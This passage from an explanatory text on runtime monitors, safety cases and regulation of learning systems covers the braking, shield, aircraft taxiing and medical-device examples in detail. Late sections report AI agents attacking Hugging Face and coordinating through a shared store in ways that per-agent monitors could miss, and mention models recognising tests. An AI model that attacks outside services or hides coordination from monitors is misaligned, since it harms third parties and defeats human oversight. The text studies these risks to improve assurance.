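| 2 m/s² | 27 m | 7.7 m/s |

If braking is only a fifth weaker than assumed, the vehicle hits the obstacle at almost half its original speed. This happens even though the monitor and fallback controller work correctly, because the proof applies only to a vehicle with the assumed braking.

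Engineers can design for the weakest braking they consider possible, but then the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary on a dry road. They can also have the monitor check the assumption. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends letting the advanced controller operate only while the assumptions behind its safety conditions hold. A vehicle that measures its own deceleration could update the value of *a*, much as the robots in earlier sections updated their self-models. But this brings a learned number into the verified part. A cautious design would let the software lower the assumed braking but allow only an engineer to raise it.

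Nesti and colleagues had this problem with a small rover, whose wheels slipped on a corridor floor. They set its safety zones by experiment instead of from equations. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The published results are example runs, so they don't give a failure rate.

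The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. If it switches back as soon as the machine is recoverable, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. In a second experiment, Nesti and colleagues used a neural network to balance an upright pendulum. The monitor calculated an index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. A value of 1 marked the edge of the region from which the fallback controller should be able to recover. The monitor switched to the fallback controller when the index was above 1 and returned control to the network only when it was below 0.1.

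The researchers checked the edge of that region by varying the numbers in their model by 5 per cent. They found no unrecoverable state inside the region, though they note that such sampling isn't a proof. They also left out the one-cycle prediction to save computing time. This worked in their tests, but a bad command could in principle push the pendulum past recovery before the next check.

### Shields and barrier functions

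In reinforcement learning, a shield similarly checks the policy's commands and blocks dangerous actions. Hobbs and colleagues note that the term usually refers to a check used during training.

A common kind of shield works with a finite list of states. It allows an action only if the machine could still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, whichever of the action's possible results occurs. To find the allowed actions, a program first removes all forbidden states from the list. It then removes any state in which every action might lead to a removed one, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The allowed actions are those that cannot lead to a removed state.

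Suppose a rover on a grid moves two squares per step, can change its speed by one square per step, and has four free squares before a wall. Speeding up to three would leave one free square. On the next step the rover would have to move at least two squares and would hit the wall, so the shield blocks the action. Keeping the same speed would leave two free squares, enough to slow to one square per step and then stop. The shield needs a model that includes every possible result of each action. If the rover sometimes skids and the model leaves this out, the shield may allow an action that leads to a collision.

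Control barrier functions do the same job for continuous movement, and they intervene gradually. Engineers define a function *h* that is zero or more in safe states. For the vehicle, leaving out the delay, *h* can be the distance that would remain after full braking:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

The filter then requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a constant that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. In this example, the condition limits the vehicle's acceleration to at most *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1). The next table gives the limit at 10 metres per second, with *γ* at 1 per second.

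| Clear distance | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | −4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

A Simplex monitor that ignored the delay would do nothing until 10 metres and then brake fully, whereas the barrier filter begins to slow the vehicle at 20 metres. In each cycle, the filter passes on the permitted command closest to the one the advanced controller proposed. To do this, it needs equations describing how each command changes the vehicle's speed and position, so an error in the assumed braking breaks its guarantee too.

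Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier filters avoid chattering but generally need more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), however, lists chattering among the drawbacks of safety filters. It favours Simplex for machines with little computing power.

### Taxiing with an unreliable network

Two groups tested runtime monitors on aircraft that use a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes Collins Aerospace's version. Its monitors estimate the aircraft's position without the neural network, using satellite navigation, conventional image processing or measured acceleration. The software uses the estimate with the highest confidence, and can command the aircraft to continue normally,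 slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

The engineers deliberately trained the network badly. In one test, they trained it only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon. In another, they trained it only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both tests. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that the design kept the aircraft safe despite the faulty network. The demonstration supports this conclusion for the faults tested, but without a count of runs and failures it can't show how reliable the system is.

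NASA's version ran in a flight simulator and could choose between two networks before resorting to the fallback. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a search for conditions in which the networks failed and turns the results into rules for the monitor. One network had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m. It did better around noon, but its success rate dropped from 2 p.m. because the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway. The monitor therefore allows the system to operate only from 9 a.m. to 2.30 p.m., which includes half an hour after the decline begins.

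Another rule deals with dirt on the camera lens. Dirt in certain parts of the image made the first network fail, so the monitor switches to the second network when it detects dirt there. The second network is less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt. Further rules limit how often the system may switch. He and Schumann show where each network works well, but they don't measure how much the switching improves safety.

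### Predicting when to trust a detector

A rover may have no second way to recognise a pedestrian, unlike an aircraft, which has several ways to estimate its position. *MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues) therefore predicts when the learned component will perform badly. *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) explains how this works for a rover on a building site.

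Before the rover goes into service, a program adds simulated rain, dust and lens flare to camera images and measures the effect on the object detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds. A second neural network, the behaviour oracle, learns to predict this effect from the image alone. During operation, the oracle receives the same images as the detector, and a MAPE-K loop uses its prediction to choose the rover's mode.

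| Predicted drop in recall | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Little impact | Normal operation |
| 5% to under 10% | Degraded | Stay at least 1 metre from objects, at no more than 0.2 m/s |
| 10% or more | Compromised | Stop |

In one scenario, a lorry raises a cloud of dust and the rover slows until the dust settles. In another, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the cameras and the rover stops. These scenarios show that the parts work together, but they don't measure how many collisions the method prevents.

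In the normal mode, Langford's published rules let the rover come within 0.5 metres at 0.4 metres per second when a pedestrian is in view, but require a distance of 0.8 metres and a speed of 0.3 metres per second when there is none. The two cases seem to have been swapped, but a monitor would enforce the rules as written.

### When the monitor itself has learned

The behaviour oracle is a neural network, so it can fail too. It learned from simulated rain, dust and glare, and its predictions for snow may be poor. A condition that makes the detector fail may also make the oracle fail, since both receive the same image.

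A learned fallback controller is less of a problem if the monitor is verified. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which an unverified program proposes an escape route and the monitor checks it before accepting it. If the program later fails to find a new safe route, the machine follows the last one that passed. The guarantee depends on the check, so the program does not need to be verified.

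*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines when a verified monitor may use learned information. It builds on a system for self-driving cars in which a conventional program detects obstacles from laser measurements. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program's settings. For example, if *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2 metres, the program detects an obstacle 0.6 metres high from up to 20 metres away. The car must be able to stop within this range, so with the delay and braking used earlier, its maximum safe speed is about 13 metres per second.

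The earlier system made the car stop completely whenever the neural network missed a dangerous obstacle. In the new design, the monitor first reports to the network's side of the system which limit its plan would break and requests another plan. It stops the car only if the second plan also fails the check. Bansal and colleagues prove that this is as safe as stopping at once, provided that no unsafe action ever passes the check and that a safe action always remains available.

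They also let the monitor use the neural network's lane markings, which safety standards would normally forbid. This could help the monitor ignore obstacles outside the car's path. They consider lane detection independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output. But both may use the same camera, so glare could in principle affect them at the same time.

*Assured Learning for Intelligent Dynamic Systems*, by Jado Puente, Budihartono and Cabrera Gaspar, describes a supervisor that monitors an aircraft's learning process. The supervisor calculates how closely the learning matches a healthy pattern and changes the learning settings when the two diverge. Engineers must still decide in advance what healthy learning looks like.

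### False alarms and unsafe fallbacks

A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a vehicle gets into danger on one trip in 10,000. Its monitor detects 99 per cent of these cases, but also intervenes needlessly on 1 per cent of the other trips. The monitor therefore intervenes needlessly about 100 times for every necessary intervention.

People respond to unnecessary interventions by switching the monitor off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The engineers therefore had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. They also made doing no harm its first requirement, not interfering its second, and preventing collisions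 its third.

False alarms also influenced the rover's design. Nesti and colleagues made its side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this safe because the neural network's normal output could not exceed 1 metre per second. The protection at the sides therefore relied partly on a property of the network, although the monitor was there because the network could not be trusted.

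The fallback action can be dangerous too. A car can usually stop, but a stationary aircraft on a runway may be in the path of another, and an aeroplane in flight can't stop. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling route as the safe state for an aeroplane, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Auto GCAS must not act while the aircraft is refuelling in the air, landing or flying too slowly. It must also not act if a sensor it depends on has failed, because faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

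Limits can also conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit a hill and to enter forbidden airspace. One approach is to deal with the more urgent danger first, which may mean entering the forbidden airspace to clear the hill. A single system that considers both dangers might find a route that avoids both, but it takes more time and money to develop.

### Dangers that no single monitor detects

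Separate monitors can all work as designed and still fail together. Suppose two vehicles drive towards each other at 10 metres per second, and each monitor treats the other vehicle as stationary. Each vehicle needs 12 metres to stop, so both monitors switch to braking when the vehicles are 12 metres apart, although together they need 24. Each vehicle has only 6 metres. It travels 2 metres before braking starts, brakes for 4, and is still moving at 7.7 metres per second when they collide. Each monitor needs information about the other vehicle's movement, and the monitors need an agreed assumption about how the other vehicle will respond.

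A system can also take only safe actions and still fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that driving monitors mainly check collisions, road boundaries and single manoeuvres. A delivery vehicle could pass all these checks on every detour and still run out of charge before its last stop. The framework therefore also checks whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's remaining budget to complete the mission.

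Similar gaps can occur in groups of language-model agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents coordinated through messages in a shared software store. A monitor that checked one agent at a time might have recorded little more than file uploads and missed the coordination.

### Why open-ended software work is harder

The method works well for the braking vehicle because engineers can measure the distance, predict the effect of a command and agree that standing still is usually safe. They can do much less of this for an agent that repairs web services.

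| What the method needs | Braking vehicle | Agent repairing a web service |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable limit | Distance to the obstacle | Available for spending or file access, but not for whether a repair is sensible |
| A prediction of the result | Equations of motion | Often an informed guess about other people's software |
| Time to recover | About two seconds of braking | None, once the agent has sent private data to a stranger |
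| A safe fallback | Usually standing still | Depends on the task and on whom it affects |

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose the agent is moving customer records to a new database when a monitor detects an error. Stopping may leave half the records in each database, continuing may spread the error, and restoring the old database may delete orders that arrived in the meantime. The shop's owner, customers and engineers may reasonably disagree about which option is safest, so a fallback controller has no agreed target state.

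Engineers can still enforce narrower limits, such as denying an agent permission to delete records or capping a customer-service agent's refunds at $500 a day. The cap limits the company's loss, but it applies to justified and unjustified refunds alike.

Runtime enforcement can do more where trusted software can check the agent's work. *GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex design to a hierarchy of learned agents that carry out engineering tasks and operations. A rules engine serves as the monitor, and the verified tier consists of established tools such as a validated solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm. This works for engineering calculations because a solver can compute the same quantity independently, but no comparable tool can determine whether an agent's reply to an angry customer was fair.

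## Safety cases and rules for systems that keep changing

A company that wants to use a learning machine in a hospital or an aircraft must convince people outside its engineering team that the machine is safe enough. A proof, a test result or a runtime monitor supports only a narrow claim about part of the system. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers and governments could use them for the most capable AI systems, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) re-examines the foundations of that proposal.

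A very small safety case for the bridge drone might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The drone stays at least 1 metre from the bridge |
| Argument | The planned distance of 2 metres, less 0.4 metres of position error and 0.5 metres of drift in gusts, leaves 1.1 metres |
| Evidence | A proof that the filter rejects any route closer than 2 metres, measurements of the position error, and flight tests of the drift |
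| Assumptions | The wind stays below 10 metres per second, and every rotor delivers at least 90 per cent of its commanded thrust |

If rotor four drops to 70 per cent and a gust can then push the drone 1.2 metres, the same calculation leaves only 0.4 metres. The proof and the measurements are still correct, but one of the assumptions is now false, so the argument no longer supports the claim. To keep a safety case current, engineers have to know which assumptions it depends on and notice when one fails.

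### Monitoring the assumptions

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed doing part of certification while the system runs. Certification usually means showing that developers followed a standard, such as DO-178B for aircraft software, which prescribes procedures and tests but leaves the claim and the argument for it largely implicit. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, adds that following standards works in conservative fields, where they can absorb the lessons of earlier systems, but probably works less well where innovation outpaces experience.

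In a safety case, engineers can write the assumptions out formally:

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*

This means that if assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold, the design *S* provably meets requirement *R*. Existing tools can automatically turn many such formal statements into runtime monitors. The drone would then measure the wind and the thrust of each rotor throughout the flight. The response to a failed assumption can range from a log entry to an immediate repair, because a weak rotor matters much less 20 metres from the bridge than at two metres.

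Some assumptions are impossible to monitor directly. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and its restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty. Nothing on board could reliably count the faulty ones. For such cases, Rushby suggests recording how the software behaves during thorough testing and raising an alarm when its behaviour in service departs from that record. This suits a fixed program, but a system that learns also departs from its tested behaviour when it adapts successfully, so the alarm would sound for improvements as well as malfunctions.

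The choice of what to monitor also matters. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier gave correct commands but had a fault that kept them from reaching the pumps. The backup did not take over because the computers did not report that both had failed. The requirements were at fault, so monitoring each computer against them would not have revealed the problem. Rushby recommends monitoring properties of the whole aircraft instead, such as whether the pumps run at least once an hour.

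A monitor can also cause harm. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a violent upset when their displays went blank. The display system had registered a real roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible and reset itself. Rushby proposes deriving such responses from a formal model of the whole system, which guarantees that they are correct relative to the model. Certifiers can then concentrate on the model, although they still have to judge whether it covers cases such as a real roll that fast. Rushby's proposal moves some of the evidence to runtime, but he regards certification as ultimately a human judgement, and people remain responsible for checking what produces that evidence.

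### Safety cases completed during operation

ENTRUST, a method described in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), lets a self-adaptive system supply part of its own safety case. Engineers start from a reusable argument pattern, drawn in a standard notation that links claims to evidence. Before delivery, they fill in the evidence about the controller (the managing system). The software adds the evidence about each adaptation during operation, because the system doesn't make those decisions until then.

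For the sensor network, the unfinished part might be the claim that the current configuration loses fewer than 10 per cent of packets. When the software selects option B, it would insert the model checker's predicted loss of 9 per cent as evidence. If interference later raises the predicted loss to 11 per cent, the software would switch to another option and replace the evidence.

Engineers check the controller in advance, but nobody has to review the completed case before the system acts on it. ENTRUST also assumes that the managed system and its requirements are correct. So if the interference measurements are out of date, the software could produce a complete, well-organised safety case with a false conclusion.

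Fisher, Collins and colleagues gave the system a narrower task in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018). By "self-certification" they mean that the system checks whether it is still within the bounds under which a regulator certified it. They do not expect it to recertify itself outside those bounds. Their design compares the system's self-model with a safety model, which contains the assumptions and limits from the original safety case.

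In their example, a drone must send its flight status to a ground station at least once a second. Its self-model defines the antenna as working if and only if it can send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a runtime monitor infers that the drone can no longer send and reports a safety violation. The drone's decision-making software then looks for a remedy. It may find that only reception has failed, or that another component can send the status instead. Otherwise the drone may have to make an emergency landing.

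The example also shows why monitors need checking. The monitor infers from a broken antenna that sending has failed, but by the stated definition a broken antenna means only that sending or receiving has failed. Here the mistake only causes a false alarm, but a similar one elsewhere could hide a real violation. Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand because safety cases are large and informal. The engineers would then verify the monitors formally, which is often easier than verifying the whole system. People still have to check that each monitor matches its safety case.

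A research project led by the University of Texas at Austin would revise the certificate as well. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) reports that the project's researchers treat certification as a process that lasts for a system's whole life and decides which uses and surroundings are acceptable. They compare this with clinical trials, which start in limited conditions and expand as evidence accumulates. The bridge drone might first inspect empty bridges in light wind, then work in stronger wind, and only later fly above traffic. After a bad result, it could be restricted to narrower conditions again.

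The six-university project is studying how to collect safety expectations from designers, operators and users, how to verify components that learn, and how guarantees weaken outside tested conditions. Its test cases include firefighting on ships and clearing underwater mines. Developers, regulators and operators would share the checking and stay in closer contact than they do now. The project does not assume a particular regulatory system, so it leaves open who would have authority to withdraw a permission.

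### Aviation: freezing the model before use

Existing rules take three main approaches to learning systems. They allow only models that stay fixed in use, permit changes within a range approved in advance, or require a new assessment after a substantial change.

Aviation authorities have started with fixed models. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which is for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal guidance that builds on this work. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change,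 and plans to assure the safety of each separately. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been developing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, whose drafts also concentrate on models trained before use.

Even fixed models raise unsolved problems. *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, a presentation for NASA by Morris and Brat (2025), says that conventional aircraft software has an established route to certification, but that it was not clear whether AI-enabled systems had one. Their approach is to carefully modify existing industry standards and involve the certifying authorities.

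Engineers can still collect data in service, retrain a frozen model on the ground and submit the new version for approval. Until that version is approved, the aircraft keeps any weakness the data revealed. For a language-model agent, a rule of this kind would have to cover the memory, tools and control code as well as the model.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get future changes approved in advance. Congress gave this practice a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

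FDA guidance, in its August 2025 version, recommends three parts for a plan covering AI software:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the planned changes, and explains which ones are automatic and whether they apply to all devices or only to some.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against stated criteria and install the update.
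- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The changes must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. A plan to "improve accuracy using new data" would not meet that standard because it sets no limit on what may change.

Here the FDA checks the procedure in advance, and the maker checks each change. Protection therefore depends heavily on how good the maker's tests are and whether the maker follows the plan. Changes outside the plan remain under the FDA's ordinary rules, which require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

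### The EU: reassessment after a substantial change

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", among other features. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so both frozen and learning systems can qualify.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles the FDA's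 use of change plans.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of high-risk systems that learn in operation to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops.

Who performs the checks depends on the product. The provider carries out the assessment itself for many high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as screening job applicants, but an independent organisation takes part for most medical devices that count as high-risk.

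These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that most of these duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices. In the example below, we assume that the Act's high-risk rules still cover these devices in 2028.

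### A device that relearns its threshold

Suppose a bedside monitor calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 for each adult patient and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The threshold is 0.60 on delivery, and once a month the software can relearn it from the hospital's own data, within a range of 0.50 to 0.70. The maker must show that the monitor detects at least 85 per cent of patients who deteriorate and gives no more than 10 false alarms per 100 patient-days. The figures below are invented test results for this monitor.

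| Threshold | Deteriorating patients detected | False alarms per 100 patient-days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 97% | 12 |
| 0.50 | 95% | 8 |
| 0.60 | 92% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 87% | 3 |

A higher threshold can only reduce the number of alarms, so the monitor detects the fewest patients at 0.70 and gives the most false alarms at 0.50. It meets the requirements at both thresholds, so it also meets them at every threshold in between, at least for patients like those in the tests. The maker doesn't need to test each value separately.

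The next table applies if the FDA has authorised the range in a change control plan and the maker has described that range in its EU technical documentation.

| Change | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold moves from 0.60 to 0.56 and passes the planned tests | No new submission | No new conformity assessment |
| The maker wants to use a threshold of 0.45 | New submission, because the change is outside the plan and could significantly affect safety | New assessment, because false alarms exceed the limit that the maker used to show compliance |
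| The maker wants a wider range for future learning | Generally a new submission, because the plan itself changes | New assessment if the wider range affects compliance |
| The maker wants to offer the monitor for children | New submission, because the intended use changes | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

If an update would move the threshold to 0.56 but fails a planned test, the monitor must keep the old value, even though 0.56 is within the range. The EU's medical device rules may also require a review of changes that the AI Act allows.

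The monitor could still adjust its threshold wrongly within the permitted range. Suppose that, of 100 alarms, 40 concern patients who would have deteriorated, and nurses treat 30 of them in time. If the software counts an alarm as correct only when the patient deteriorates, it will record 10 correct alarms and 90 false ones, although only 60 were false. It will then tend to raise the threshold because it has counted successful treatments as false alarms. At 0.70, the monitor would miss 13 of every 100 deteriorating patients instead of 8. Article 15(4) covers feedback loops of this kind. The approved range limits the harm, but to prevent it, the maker must record which patients were treated and account for the treatment during learning.

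### Safety cases for AI training

Companies that develop large AI models have begun to apply safety cases to training itself. On 28 September 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face and further incidents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable models). OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

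A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that changes throughout the run, so testing the model at the start is not enough. OpenAI's guidelines therefore combine training that discourages harmful behaviour with containment and live monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers should store agents' records where nobody can alter them, attack their own isolated environments to find weaknesses, and track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines do not cover use of the model inside or outside the company.

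They do cover how the case is checked. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a colleague who did not write the case must write a dissenting report that looks for its flaws, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if it discovers a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the case. This last requirement allows for a safety case to expire, as in the drone example.

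OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models shortly before it published the guidelines. It resumed on 1 October, with additional safeguards and no internet access for frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave.

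The dissenting colleague and the leaders with a veto all work for the company whose run they may stop. Outsiders can find things they miss. NDTV reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run.

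The assessors' independence has limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Under the terms Apollo Research published, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how such removals affect its conclusions, which would tell readers that evidence was missing but not what it was.

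### Agents that revise themselves every day

Critics can object that all these rules suit a device with one adjustable number much better than they suit an agent that rewrites its own instructions. The agent that repairs web services might add a note to its memory every day. A strict freeze would forbid these notes, and the developer could not describe them in a change plan because nobody knows in advance what they will say. If each note required a new two-week assessment, assessors could keep up with only 26 of a year's 365 versions. They would also have little evidence about each version, since by the 3/*n* rule 24 hours without failure supports only a claim that the version fails less than once every eight hours on average.

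The threshold example strengthens the objection. The maker could approve a whole range of thresholds by testing its two ends because a higher threshold always means fewer alarms. Notes in ordinary language have no such order, so a note about restarting a database can't be approved by testing a note on either side of it. One extra word can also reverse a note's meaning.

Developers could respond by releasing changes in batches. The agent would collect proposed notes for a month, and the developer would test them together before putting them into use. Each version would then run for long enough to produce some evidence, but the agent could repeat a known mistake for up to a month. That delay would be acceptable for many services, but an agent that defends a network against new attacks may need to adapt the same day.

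Another possibility is to certify the limits around the agent instead of its contents, as in the Simplex design. For example, a plan could let the agent revise its notes freely but forbid it from ever deleting customer records or changing its own permissions. This answers the objection only for harms that trusted software can detect.

Regulators could also approve the procedure that accepts or rejects changes, as the FDA does in part when it reviews a modification protocol. For an agent that revises itself daily, the developer would need good evidence that the procedure catches harmful changes, and the agent must not be able to edit the procedure. The available evidence is uneven, because the DoppelVet check worked well in simulated grids but did not clearly work well in customer-service conversations, which are much closer to this agent's work.

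The objection is therefore convincing against rules that rely on describing or reviewing each daily change, but less so against rules that limit what those changes can affect. Applied strictly, the EU's rules would probably prevent a provider from letting a high-risk system revise itself without limit, since blanket permission to change anything is hardly a description of changes determined in advance. That restriction seems reasonable while nobody can show that the revisions are safe, but it applies only to high-risk systems. An agent that repairs an online shop's website would probably not count as one, so neither Article 15(4) nor Article 43(4) would apply to it, however often it rewrote its own instructions.
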